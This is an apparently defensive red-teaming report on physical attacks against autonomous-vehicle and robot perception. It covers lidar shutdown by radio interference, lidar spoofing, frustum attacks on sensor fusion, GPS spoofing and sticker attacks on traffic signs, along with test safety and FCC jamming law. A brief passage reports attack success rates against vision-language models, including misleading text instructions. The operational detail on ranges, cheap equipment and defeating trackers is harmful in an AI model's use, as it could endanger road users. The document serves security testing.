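For safety, the team limited its transmitter to about 2 watts. In the physical tests, a pedestrian stood 2, 4 or 6 metres from the lidar. The researchers measured how well the box a detection model drew around the pedestrian overlapped the correct box, where 1 is a perfect match. The interference reduced the overlap from 0.56 to 0.37 at 2 metres, from 0.38 to 0.22 at 4 metres, and from 0.43 to 0.22 at 6 metres. It also produced five or six false objects per frame.

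The most alarming figures in the study come from simulation. For example, one model's pedestrian-detection rate, measured with a strict overlap requirement, dropped from 46% to 15% when Bhupathiraju and colleagues extrapolated the measured disturbance to a transmitter setting 45 decibels above the one they had used. On the ordinary decibel scale, that is about 30,000 times the power, or roughly 60 kilowatts, and an attacker is unlikely to be able to carry such a powerful transmitter in a car.

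In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of what range errors do at realistic power. With stronger equipment than the earlier team's, they could reliably shift points by up to 10 cm. When they added random errors of that size to recorded driving data, all five detection models they tested kept more than 92% of their normal score. Range errors alone therefore look like a modest threat to car detection, though they may affect pedestrian detection more because pedestrians are smaller.

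Bhupathiraju and colleagues also proposed a simple brightness check. Strong interference makes the affected points look about five times dimmer than normal, and a brightness threshold detected every simulated attack on a standard dataset with no false alarms. If an attack deletes points instead of moving them, there is no brightness to measure.

### Making a lidar shut itself down

Lidars monitor their own temperature, supply voltage and motor speed, partly because a laser beam that stopped sweeping could injure someone's eyes. A lidar may discard points as unreliable after a minor fault, and it switches off after a serious one. Jin and colleagues triggered both responses with radio interference.

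During interference at one frequency, the VLP-16's temperature reading, which should have been about 40°C, swung between −200°C and 150°C, and the points disappeared. At another frequency, the reported motor speed fell from 600 revolutions per minute to 19, and the lidar switched off until someone restarted it. On a test bench, the researchers confirmed that interference could falsify the output of the same type of speed sensor.

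Strong interference can also remove points by overwhelming the receiver. To tell the two causes apart, the team slowly reduced the power. The points returned gradually at some frequencies, which suggests the receiver was recovering, and all at once at others, which suggests a fault warning had cleared. A red team should repeat this test, because better shielding of the receiver won't help if the fault is in the temperature sensor.

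Jin and colleagues tested five commercial lidars from 30 cm away. The last two in the table are solid-state models that carmakers fit to production vehicles.

| Lidar | Range errors | Missing points | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Yes | All | Yes |
| RS-16 | Yes | All | Not observed |
| RS-Bpearl | Not observed | Some | Not observed |
| RS-M1 | Yes | Some | Yes |
| RS-M1P | Yes | Some | Not observed |

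The more serious effects were achieved at short range. Shutdown worked from 30 cm on the VLP-16 and 50 cm on the RS-M1. Outdoors, the team made a car invisible to the VLP-16 from up to 5.5 metres away when the transmitter was almost in line with the car, and from any direction within 1.5 metres. At 1 metre, the attack still succeeded with the antenna pointed 35 degrees to one side.

In two moving tests below 10 km/h, the attackers tried to hide their own car from a vehicle carrying a VLP-16 lidar. The detection model missed the attackers' car in 87.2% of 500 frames when the two cars drove close together, and in 83.5% of 200 frames when the lidar vehicle turned within 4 metres of the parked attackers. The team did not test a commercial self-driving car, which would have other sensors to rely on.

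They could also add false points, more than 16,000 at a time on the VLP-16, and arrange them in the shape of a pedestrian. To do this, they had to synchronise the interference with the lidar's laser pulses, much as in a laser attack.

If the lidar stays off, the delivery robot could be stuck for much longer than the five minutes its thieves need, unless the operator could drive it with the cameras alone. The 3-metre minimum in the company's scope would exclude this attack.

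### Which sensors researchers have covered

Research on out-of-band attacks has focused on microphones. A 2025 table of attacks by Xiao and colleagues lists about 20 papers on injecting false sound into microphones, eight on creating false touches on touchscreens, and five on disturbing motion sensors with sound. It lists only two on injecting false content into camera images by radio and one, by Jin and colleagues, on lidar electronics. None is aimed specifically at the circuits of a radar or a satellite-navigation receiver. The table omits at least one study, by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, but the imbalance is too large for a few omissions to explain.

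Xiao and colleagues include eavesdropping through a sensor among attackers' goals, along with jamming and spoofing. Nine papers on motion sensors concern eavesdropping, for instance by recovering speech from the vibrations it causes in a phone. This research matters for privacy but does little to help a red team determine whether a vehicle will stop.

The survey also rates attacks by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge they require. Radio attacks usually have a short range, with many demonstrated only within 10 cm, and are often expensive. Cheap hand-held equipment can blind optical sensors with light from more than 10 metres away, although holding the beam steady at that distance usually takes a fixed mount.

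These ratings describe what a laboratory used, which may be more than an attacker needs. The table puts the lidar attack in its most expensive band, above $10,000. Jin and colleagues used equipment in that price range to search for weaknesses, then reproduced the range errors, missing points and shutdown on the VLP-16 with a $168 set-up. A red team that used such a table to rule out expensive attacks would have dropped this one. The table also records only false readings for the attack and omits the shutdowns.

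### What compatibility tests cover

Vehicles already undergo tests in strong radio fields as part of checks for electromagnetic compatibility, which means that a device neither disturbs the equipment around it nor malfunctions because of it. UN Regulation No. 10 sets the compatibility requirements for vehicles in Europe and many other markets. In a typical immunity test, engineers put the vehicle into a defined operating state, expose it to a field of a set strength, step through a range of frequencies and watch for listed failures. The vehicle passes if none occurs.

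In an immunity test, the list of failures that testers look for matters as much as the strength of the field. UNECE's *Regulation No 10 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2012) concentrates on functions such as direct control of the vehicle and the protection of road users. A tester who watches for unwanted braking has no particular reason to notice that a lidar's points have moved by 10 cm, or that a strip of false colour has appeared across a camera image.

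Regulators have been widening the test. The seventh series of amendments to ECE R.10, which Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* dates to June 2025, extends the immunity sweep to 6 GHz. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) explains that this is to make vehicles robust to current mobile services, so the change was not aimed at attackers. The amendments also introduce a reverberation chamber for testing components. Its metal walls reflect the radio waves, so they reach the component from many directions. This could reveal weaknesses that a single antenna would miss. That may matter for lidars, because Jin and colleagues suspected that direction explained why three of the models they tested lost only some of their points.

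The rules have been slower to cover automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a first supplement to the seventh series that adds missing failure criteria for testing automated driving systems in braking mode. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to add automated driving systems' sensor performance to the functions that must withstand interference, and to test vehicles while the system is driving. A certificate issued without those additions is weak evidence that the perception system worked properly during the test.

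### Can a certified product still fail?

Jin and colleagues say their results show that lidars can fail despite rigorous compatibility testing. All five of their lidars lost points, but the researchers describe such testing only as general practice and don't document which tests each unit had passed, or at what field strength. From 30 cm away, their transmitter may have produced a stronger field than the lidars were certified to withstand. In open space, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so moving a transmitter from 3 metres to 30 cm makes the field about ten times stronger.

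There are still good reasons to expect failures at certified strength. A standard test uses the same few kinds of signal on every product, while an attacker can choose one that suits a particular circuit. When Jin and colleagues changed the frequency very slightly, the errors on the VLP-16 changed from a regular wave to an apparently random scatter. A test that sweeps frequencies in coarse steps could miss the more harmful pattern. A standard signal also would not be synchronized with the lidar's laser, and creating a false pedestrian required that synchronization. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen add that compatibility engineers who study deliberate interference are often thinking of powerful, destructive transmissions. But an attacker who wants a believable false reading has to avoid breaking the sensor.

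A compatibility test exposes a product to electromagnetic fields, not sound, so a drone could pass it and still have a gyroscope that resonates with sound from a loudspeaker.

A red team can check whether compatibility testing missed a weakness in its target if it obtains the test report, including the field strengths, frequency steps, signal types and failures the testers looked for. It should first repeat the certified test while recording the sensor's raw output, then keep the field at the same strength and try signals chosen for that sensor. A failure in the first round means that the original testers weren't monitoring the output that would have revealed it. A failure only in the second supports the claim that chosen signals can cause failures the standard test signals don't. If the sensor fails only in a stronger field, the owner has to decide how close an attacker could realistically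 bring a transmitter.

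## From a false reading to a wrong action: tests on whole systems

A few false lidar points do not make a car brake unless the error persists through tracking, sensor fusion and planning. An attack that nearly always fools a sensor or model may therefore not change how the car drives. But a later stage can also enlarge a small error.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 121 papers to trace sensor errors caused by attacks through cars, ground robots and drones. Whether an error leads to a wrong action depends largely on how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears.

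### Tracking: how long a deception has to last

Suppose a tracker ignores a new object until the detector has reported it in five consecutive frames. If a spoofing attack creates a false car in a share p of frames, its chance of succeeding in any given five frames is

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

An attack that fools the detector in 80% of frames gets past the tracker 33% of the time, because 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Raising the per-frame rate to 95% more than doubles the chance of getting past the tracker, to 77%.

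This arithmetic assumes that frames fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. If the attacker's laser slips off the lidar for one second in every five and works perfectly otherwise, the attack still succeeds in 80% of frames. But at ten frames a second, the tracker receives 40 false detections in a row and will certainly start following the false car.

The attacker may also have more than five frames to work with. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of working in each frame, the chance of at least one run of five successes is 92% over the 20 frames of a two-second attack, compared with 33% over five frames.

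The five-frame rule also helps an attacker who wants to hide something. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the detector in 96% of frames, the chance that the detector finds him in five given frames in a row is about one in ten million. A tracker that has not already started following him probably never will. Requiring fewer frames would make it harder to hide the pedestrian, but it would also make it easier to create a false car.

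A tracker can also introduce errors. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" without moving it. The tracker handled the two types separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track after half a second. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the vehicle had no forecast of where the car was going. The researchers changed the label in software, and a physical attack would still have to produce the wrong label for long enough to have this effect.

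### Fusion, planning and fallback

In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each have their own detector, and the software compares the results. If it accepts an object only when both detectors report it, an attacker can't create a false car by attacking the lidar alone, but can hide a real one by attacking either sensor. If one report is enough, the attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a car but only one to create a false car. Early fusion combines the sensors' data before detection, and it is harder to predict which sensor will determine the result when they disagree.

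A false object that gets through sensor fusion must still affect the planner's decisions to cause a wrong action. A false car far down the road does not call for hard braking, and Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to spoof an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar. An attacker could instead make a more distant false car appear to drift towards the vehicle's lane. The prediction software may then forecast a collision, and the planner may brake in response.

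Driving software often contains simple precautions that research set-ups omit. Researchers have fooled the kind of neural network that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, uses to predict other vehicles' movements. But Apollo relies on that network only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths the paths it has recorded, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that small lidar errors lead to a prediction that the car will pull out, but according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car.

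Some errors are dangerous only in particular scenes. A car that misses a stop sign breaks the law, but it won't crash unless another vehicle is coming. A red team that demonstrates a crash should therefore report how it arranged the scene and how often an attacker could expect to find one like it.

If the software notices that a sensor has become unreliable, it may slow down, stop or ask a person for help. This fallback can prevent a crash but still give the attacker what they want. The thieves in the delivery robot's scope need it to stand still for five minutes, so a cautious stop succeeds for them unless the remote operator gets it moving again.

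### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. It was unclear whether such attacks would work on other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent production cars. The attacks use printed stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign. Carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so the team designed the stickers against two public models and tested whether they also fooled the cars. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, though only one of the cars could recognise both.

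The team drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They made three runs for each combination of car, sign, attack and public model. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. With stickers on the signs, the attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacker had not seen.

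Both successful attacks affected the same car's recognition of the stop sign, but not its recognition of the speed-limit sign. The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work. The two that succeeded had reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, while an attack with a reported rate of 89.8%, which had previously fooled a commercial car, failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically stops tracking a hidden object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

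This makes signs harder to hide, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. A false sign needs to work only once. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack works with probability f at each, then

chance of hiding a sign = fᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If f is 50% and there are five moments, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of creating a false one. Like the tracker example, this calculation assumes independence.

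Wang and colleagues used a version of it to reassess the three hiding attacks, with new outdoor measurements of stop signs at distances up to 30 metres. The table compares the average success rate across distances with the estimated rate after allowing for memory.

| Attack | Known model: average | Known model: with memory | Unfamiliar models: average | Unfamiliar models: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
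| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one part of the car's approach. Against the model it was designed for, FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would have plenty of time to recognise the sign and keep it in memory.

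Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on the production cars. The one car that showed no such memory still resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some of the stickers probably failed because the carmakers' models differ from the public ones.

The low speed also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so each car had more chances to recognise the sign than it normally would. The 6.67% success rate may therefore understate the risk on a road. The team also judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the test did not establish whether the car would have stopped.

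### Lidar spoofing at road speed

In their 2025 study, Sato and colleagues compared their work with eight earlier studies of physical lidar spoofing. Three had attacked a moving lidar, at speeds of 5 km/h or less, and none of the eight had attacked a vehicle while driving software controlled it.

The team ran its own high-speed tests on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres from the lane for safety. The attackers' device was at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian, and began the attack when the car was about 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

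At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector always detected the pedestrian at distances between 10 and 40 metres. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detected someone in its lane at that distance would probably hit them. Driving faster did not make the attack less reliable.

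The results were less clear for a lidar that marks its pulses to reject false ones. At 60 km/h, the attack always hid the pedestrian beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance. If success means a missed detection, the attack made no measurable difference there.

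The team tested the complete control loop on a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable object the size of an SUV. Under attack, it failed to detect the object and drove into it. The team limited the speed in that test to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay stopped for as long as the attack continued.

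These tests show that a false lidar reading can change what a vehicle does, but not that a commercial self-driving car would crash at 60 km/h. A person was driving in the fast tests. The Autoware vehicle was slow and detected obstacles by grouping lidar points, with no camera detector as a cross-check. Sato and colleagues think the result would carry over to faster vehicles, but acknowledge that companies may have their own countermeasures. They recommend that vehicles check for the scattered points this kind of jamming produces, and slow down when they find them.

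Other teams face the same restriction on speed. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of lidar attacks using mirrors, ran its real-world tests at low speed for safety and left false braking on motorways for later work.

### False points that agree with the camera

Camera-lidar fusion can reject a false car that appears only in the lidar data. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added up to 200 false lidar points to recorded driving data without regard to the camera images. Against three of four fusion models, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

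The researchers then placed the points where they would be consistent with the camera image. A single camera records an object's direction but can't measure its distance directly, so the outline of a car in the picture could belong to an object anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and widens with distance. Part of such a pyramid is called a frustum, so the team named this the frustum attack. If false lidar points lie inside the pyramid, the software may match them with the real car and report that car at the wrong distance.

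In one example, a car 25 metres away had 238 real lidar points. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres behind it made a fusion model report the car at the false position. The camera recorded the scene correctly, but its image made the false position more credible. A vehicle that relied on this result might brake too late.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on seven models, four of which used fusion. They also tested Apollo in a driving simulator. All eight systems were vulnerable. The attack could create a false object in nearly every case when the real car was 15 to 40 metres away. It could also make six of the seven models miss about half of the cars at 35 metres.

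These rates are for the best choice of distance and number of points. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any combination they tried worked, but an attacker on the road would have to choose one without seeing the model's output. The points don't need to resemble a car, though, since points scattered at random worked about as well as points copied from real vehicles.

In a physical test, the team put the attack device behind a parked car and moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther along the same line of sight. They also tried the attack with the car moving while the lidar and the attack device stood still, but did not fully demonstrate it with the device moving too. The evidence that the attack could disrupt driving comes from the Apollo simulation, in which a sustained attack caused tracking and control errors.

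### False positions in a drone and a car

In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering several hundred metres away at White Sands, New Mexico. The false readings indicated that the drone was climbing, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

This directly demonstrated that a false sensor reading could move a real aircraft. It involved one drone that depended heavily on civil GPS, so it does not show how a machine with strong alternatives to satellite navigation would respond. Many self-driving cars also estimate their position by comparing lidar readings with a detailed map. They combine this estimate with satellite navigation and motion sensors, usually giving more weight to whichever source seems most reliable at the time.

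A simplified version with two sources shows how an attacker can exploit this. If the typical errors of the lidar and satellite positions are σ_L and σ_S, the best combined estimate is

combined position = w × satellite position + (1 − w) × lidar position

w = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_S²)

Suppose the typical error is 0.1 metres for the lidar position and 0.5 metres for the satellite position. The satellite position's weight, w, is then about 4%, so spoofing that shifts it sideways by a metre moves the combined estimate by only 4 cm. But on a stretch of road with few landmarks, the lidar error might rise to 1 metre. The satellite position's weight would then be 80%, and the same spoofing would move the estimate by 80 cm. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, that would bring a car 1.8 metres wide almost to the line.

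In *FusionRipper*, an attack that Shen and colleagues published in 2020, the attacker spoofs satellite navigation at moments when satellite navigation can override more reliable sources, according to Zhang and colleagues. The position error starts small, so the fusion software does not reject it as a sudden jump, and grows large enough to take the car off the road. The attacker has to spoof the signal without interruption, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main difficulty. The evaluation used recorded drives, so it does not show how easily someone could follow a real car and maintain the deception.

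A wrong position can also affect how the vehicle interprets its surroundings, because the software uses its own position to place other objects on the map. Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than a metre to a vehicle's position in recorded data, but left the camera and lidar data unaltered. In one case, the prediction software forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle.

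### Two readings of the results

These tests may show that redundancy and memory defeat many laboratory attacks. The sign tests support this, as do the low success rates of lidar spoofing that ignored the camera. Even driving software that relied on lidar alone could resist a crude attack. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that replaying earlier spoofing attacks never produced an obstacle in Apollo, because a real car returned many more points over a wider angle than the spoofed signals did. Later spoofing equipment has largely overcome that limit.

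Sensor fusion can carry one sensor's error into the joint estimate. Frustum attacks and *FusionRipper* exploit this by attacking only one sensor. The attacker needs to know, or guess, how the software reconciles the sensors' readings.

These readings are compatible because they mostly concern different attackers. The attacks that failed on production cars were designed for other models and not adapted to each car, while those that succeeded against fusion came from researchers who had studied how it worked. Fusion and memory therefore offer good protection against an attack designed for another model, but an owner shouldn't count on them against someone who has time to study the machine. The evidence about that kind of attacker is weaker, because much of it comes from recorded data and simulation.

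Physical tests provide at least some evidence that false readings can change a machine's behaviour. The drone descended, the Autoware vehicle hit the inflatable car, and a stereo attack triggered emergency braking on a real vehicle. None of these tests shows how often an attack would succeed against a current commercial robotaxi with all its sensors and fallback systems working.

A red team should start by trying known attacks on the complete machine, with sensor fusion and memory switched on. If those attacks fail, the team should find out which stage stopped them and design at least one attack to get past that stage. Without that second attempt, the owner learns only that the machine resists attacks designed for something else.

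### How much research tests fusion or complete vehicles

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on road vehicles' perception. Only seven studies attacked systems that combine sensors, and some of those manipulated just one sensor. In 41 of the 48, the attack altered the sensor's input. Fifteen included real-world tests, and fewer covered a range of weather and lighting.

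A real-world test may involve only a printed sign in front of a camera, or a stationary lidar outdoors, with no driving software to respond to the error. The share of studies that tested a whole machine in motion is therefore probably well below 15 in 48.

Zhang and colleagues' review, which also covers drones and ground robots, found a similar gap. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. The two reviews' counts can't be added together because their samples and definitions differ, but both suggest that researchers have tested fusion much less than the sensors that feed it.

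Khan and colleagues also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated. Some fusion systems would stop it, but the frustum attack shows that adding a camera does not help much if the false lidar points match the camera image.

The reasons for the gap are mostly practical. A team that attacks two sensors has to coordinate the false signals, and commercial developers rarely disclose how their sensor fusion works. Tests on moving vehicles require closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive equipment. Simulators are cheaper, but the popular ones were built for developing driving software and do not model details such as how a laser beam spreads or how a camera responds to excessive light. Expertise is also divided, since someone who can spoof a lidar may know little about designing an image that misleads a camera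 model.

Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack with infrared light and lidar spoofing by pasting pictures of pedestrians into recorded camera images and adding lidar points at the same positions. This method can test how fusion software responds when both sensors supply the same false object, but it does not establish whether an attacker could produce those readings on a road. The researchers acknowledge that distance, sunlight and the camera's infrared filter could all interfere.

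### Robots that turn images directly into movement

Most of this evidence concerns machines with separate software for detection, tracking and planning. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. Zhang and colleagues excluded driving systems built on such general-purpose models and those that use a single model from sensor to steering, so their findings may not apply to these designs.

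In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that checking the language of an instruction can't establish whether the resulting movement is safe. An instruction to carry a box across a room may be harmless, but the robot could still hit someone if false sensor data hides them. They recommend checking proposed movements against physical limits and adding hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands.

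A robot of this kind may have no separate tracker that waits for five detections and no list of detected objects that a red team can inspect. If an attack fails, the team may not be able to tell which part of the model stopped it. The team can still give the robot the same task many times, with and without the attack, and compare its movements.

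## Running the tests: sites, permissions and safety

Red teams usually start with tests on a computer and work up to tests on a moving machine outdoors. Each step is more realistic than the last, but it costs more, allows fewer runs and puts more people at risk.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and replayed data | How models and sensor fusion respond to thousands of chosen errors | Whether an attacker could cause those errors on a road |
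| Sensor on a bench | Whether a signal gets into a sensor and what it does to the raw output | The effects of distance, sunlight, movement and the planner |
| Shielded chamber | How a sensor or vehicle responds to radio signals that would be illegal outdoors | Behaviour over long distances or in an ordinary scene |
| Closed track | Whether the machine brakes, swerves or stops | How other traffic would react |
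| Outdoor range with live transmissions | How receivers cope with real satellites, terrain and moving jammers | How often a real attacker would succeed |

### Simulation and replayed data

A computer can run far more attacks than a team could stage outdoors. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) describes a platform for attacking vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The questions concern physical tasks, such as predicting what a car will do next or judging whether a robot has finished a job. The researchers applied 12 attack methods to 832 cases and tried the results on 13 models, making 129,792 tests. They prepared each attack without access to the target model and gave it one attempt.

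| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Misleading instructions added to the text | 64.8% |
| Chain-of-Attack, the strongest of the small changes to the image | 54.6% |
| Blending the image with another, with no optimisation | 44.8% |
| PhysPatch, which confines its changes to physically plausible parts of the scene | 33.0% |

The models gave wrong answers in about 33% of cases without any attack. PhysPatch therefore seems to have added almost nothing, although it is the method that most resembles a printed pattern on a road. Blending two images did about as well as several of the optimised attacks. The most successful method requires control over the model's text input, which a stranger at the roadside would not normally have.

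A red team can use such results to choose between models or to decide which attacks to test outdoors. They are weak evidence of how a real robot would behave, because the attacks altered stored images and text, and success was judged by the model's answers rather than a robot's movements.

Outdoor tests can't cover everything either. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It recommends modelling to complement and improve live tests. A red team could, for example, simulate a patch at hundreds of distances and angles, then print it and test it at the few that were most informative.

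Replaying recorded sensor data makes the input more realistic and keeps it identical from run to run, so engineers can compare two versions of the software fairly. But a recording can't respond to what the software does, so if the software brakes, the next frame still comes from a car that kept going.

Laboratories could feed recordings of radio interference into a receiver through a cable without broadcasting anything, but good recordings are also scarce. In September 2026 Testnor, a company that helps to run Norway's Jammertest, began a two-year project to record the interference there. Until then, according to ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, there had been no scalable way to obtain genuine, well-documented recordings.

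### Benches, chambers and tracks

On a bench, a team can vary one property of the attack and hold everything else constant. This makes it the best place to find out why a sensor fails, as researchers did with the lidars that lost points under radio interference. But bench distances are short, and an attack that works from 30 cm may not work from the kerb.

A shielded chamber has metal walls that keep radio energy in, often with absorbing material inside to reduce reflections. A large one can hold a whole vehicle with its wheels on rollers. The vehicle receives no real satellite signals there, so engineers have to simulate them. Its cameras and lidar detect walls instead of a street. Sensor fusion may therefore behave differently than it would on a road.

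The team should also measure how much signal leaks out. A leak of a millionth of a watt, spread evenly in all directions, would reach a satellite-navigation receiver 10 metres away roughly 20,000 times stronger than the satellites' own signals.

On a closed track, testers can let the machine act on a false reading. The track keeps the public away from misleading signs and swerving vehicles, but radio signals can still travel past the fence. The target should be a soft object, such as a dummy or an inflatable car, so that a run can end in a collision without hurting anyone.

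A safety driver limits what a track test can show. To stop before an obstacle, the driver needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 27 metres. If the automated system would normally brake later than this, the driver has to intervene before anyone knows whether the attack succeeded. The team should record such a run as an intervention, not as a crash or a safe stop. With a soft target and a low enough speed, the driver can let the run continue.

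The driver's controls must not depend on anything under attack. A wireless emergency stop is dangerous in a jamming test if it needs a clear signal to work, so the machine should stop whenever it loses that signal. If the test includes a human supervisor's response, someone other than the safety driver should play the supervisor, because the safety driver knows when the attack will start and an ordinary supervisor would have to notice it unprompted.

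### Lasers and bright lights

Attacks with light need no radio licence but can injure people. Most vehicle lidars are safe to look at, partly because the beam sweeps past and doesn't rest on an eye. But an attacker's laser may stay on one point on a moving car, close to the driver's face. Infrared light is especially dangerous because people can't see it, so they don't blink or look away.

A laser safety officer can estimate how far away a beam remains hazardous. Ignoring its initial width, the distance is roughly

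hazard distance = √(4P / (πE)) / φ

where P is the laser's power, E is the exposure limit for the eye in watts per square metre, and φ is the angle at which the beam spreads, in radians. Halving the spread doubles the hazard distance. A tight beam, which an attacker wants for long range, is therefore also dangerous over a long range. The limit depends on the wavelength, the pulses and how long someone might be exposed, so a figure calculated for one laser does not apply to another.

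A laser beam remains hazardous beyond the target, so it needs a solid, non-reflective backstop. Windscreens and road signs can also reflect the beam to the side. In the United States, aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft is a federal crime, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks people to notify it before outdoor laser work that could affect aircraft. Light too weak to damage an eye can still dazzle a passing driver, and flashing light can trigger seizures in some people. If an attack falsifies a lidar's reported motor speed, the lidar itself can become a hazard because it may not switch off its laser when the beam stops sweeping.

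### Why the owner's consent is not enough

The owner of a delivery robot can consent to having it jammed, but can't consent for the phones, ambulances and aircraft that receive the same signals. In open space, a transmitter of power P exceeds a harmful level S, in watts per square metre, out to a distance of

r = √(P / (4πS))

Cutting a transmitter's power to a hundredth reduces the distance at which it can interfere only to a tenth. Hills and the curve of the Earth protect many receivers on the ground, but a high-flying aircraft may have a clear line to the transmitter. AVweb's *GPS Interference Notam For Southwest* reported a 2016 warning about GPS tests in the south-western United States. At 40,000 feet, the affected area was 950 nautical miles (about 1,760 km) across. The FAA advised pilots of one type of business jet to avoid the area because the interference might affect its flight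 stability controls.

Authorities can warn pilots about GPS interference tests but can't remove the risk. For a test in Alabama in May and June 2025, FAA's *GPS Interference Testing* (2025) said pilots would get notices at least 24 hours ahead and should check frequently for changes.

US federal law prohibits operating, marketing or selling equipment that jams authorised radio communications, including GPS, according to an alert from the communications regulator, the FCC (2020). There is no exemption for use in a business, classroom, home or vehicle, so a company may not jam its own robot in its own car park. Offenders risk fines, seizure of the equipment and prison. Anyone who operates a radio transmitter also needs a licence or other authorisation, and this applies to spoofing as well as jamming.

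Companies and local authorities apply to the FCC for permission to transmit. The President has authority over federal agencies' transmitters, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration publishes the rules for them in a manual.

On 2 July 2026, the FCC began allowing private jamming tests in limited circumstances. Under *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026), a company may jam the radio link between a drone and its ground station if it controls both the jammer and the equipment being jammed, has an experimental authorisation, and causes no harmful interference to anyone else. The tests must be of counter-drone equipment, or of a drone's resistance to it, and must be for federal, state or local authorities. The ruling relies on a definition of interference as the effect of "unwanted energy", and the FCC reasons that the energy isn't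 unwanted when a company deliberately jams its own link.

The ruling does not cover jamming satellite navigation. Its reasoning would be hard to extend that far, because a company may own the receiver but doesn't control the satellites. The ruling also doesn't help a company that wants to jam a delivery robot or a self-driving car.

A companion ruling, the FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026), confirms that the ban on deliberate interference does not bind the federal government. A contractor can share this exemption when working for a federal agency with authority to act against drones. The agency must control the equipment, take responsibility for compliance and supervise the operator.

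CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked for reconsideration of both rulings in August 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that a federal appeals court has already interpreted the ban to include interference with one's own communications. The deadline for the last round of comments was 29 September. A team that plans to rely on either ruling should check its status first.

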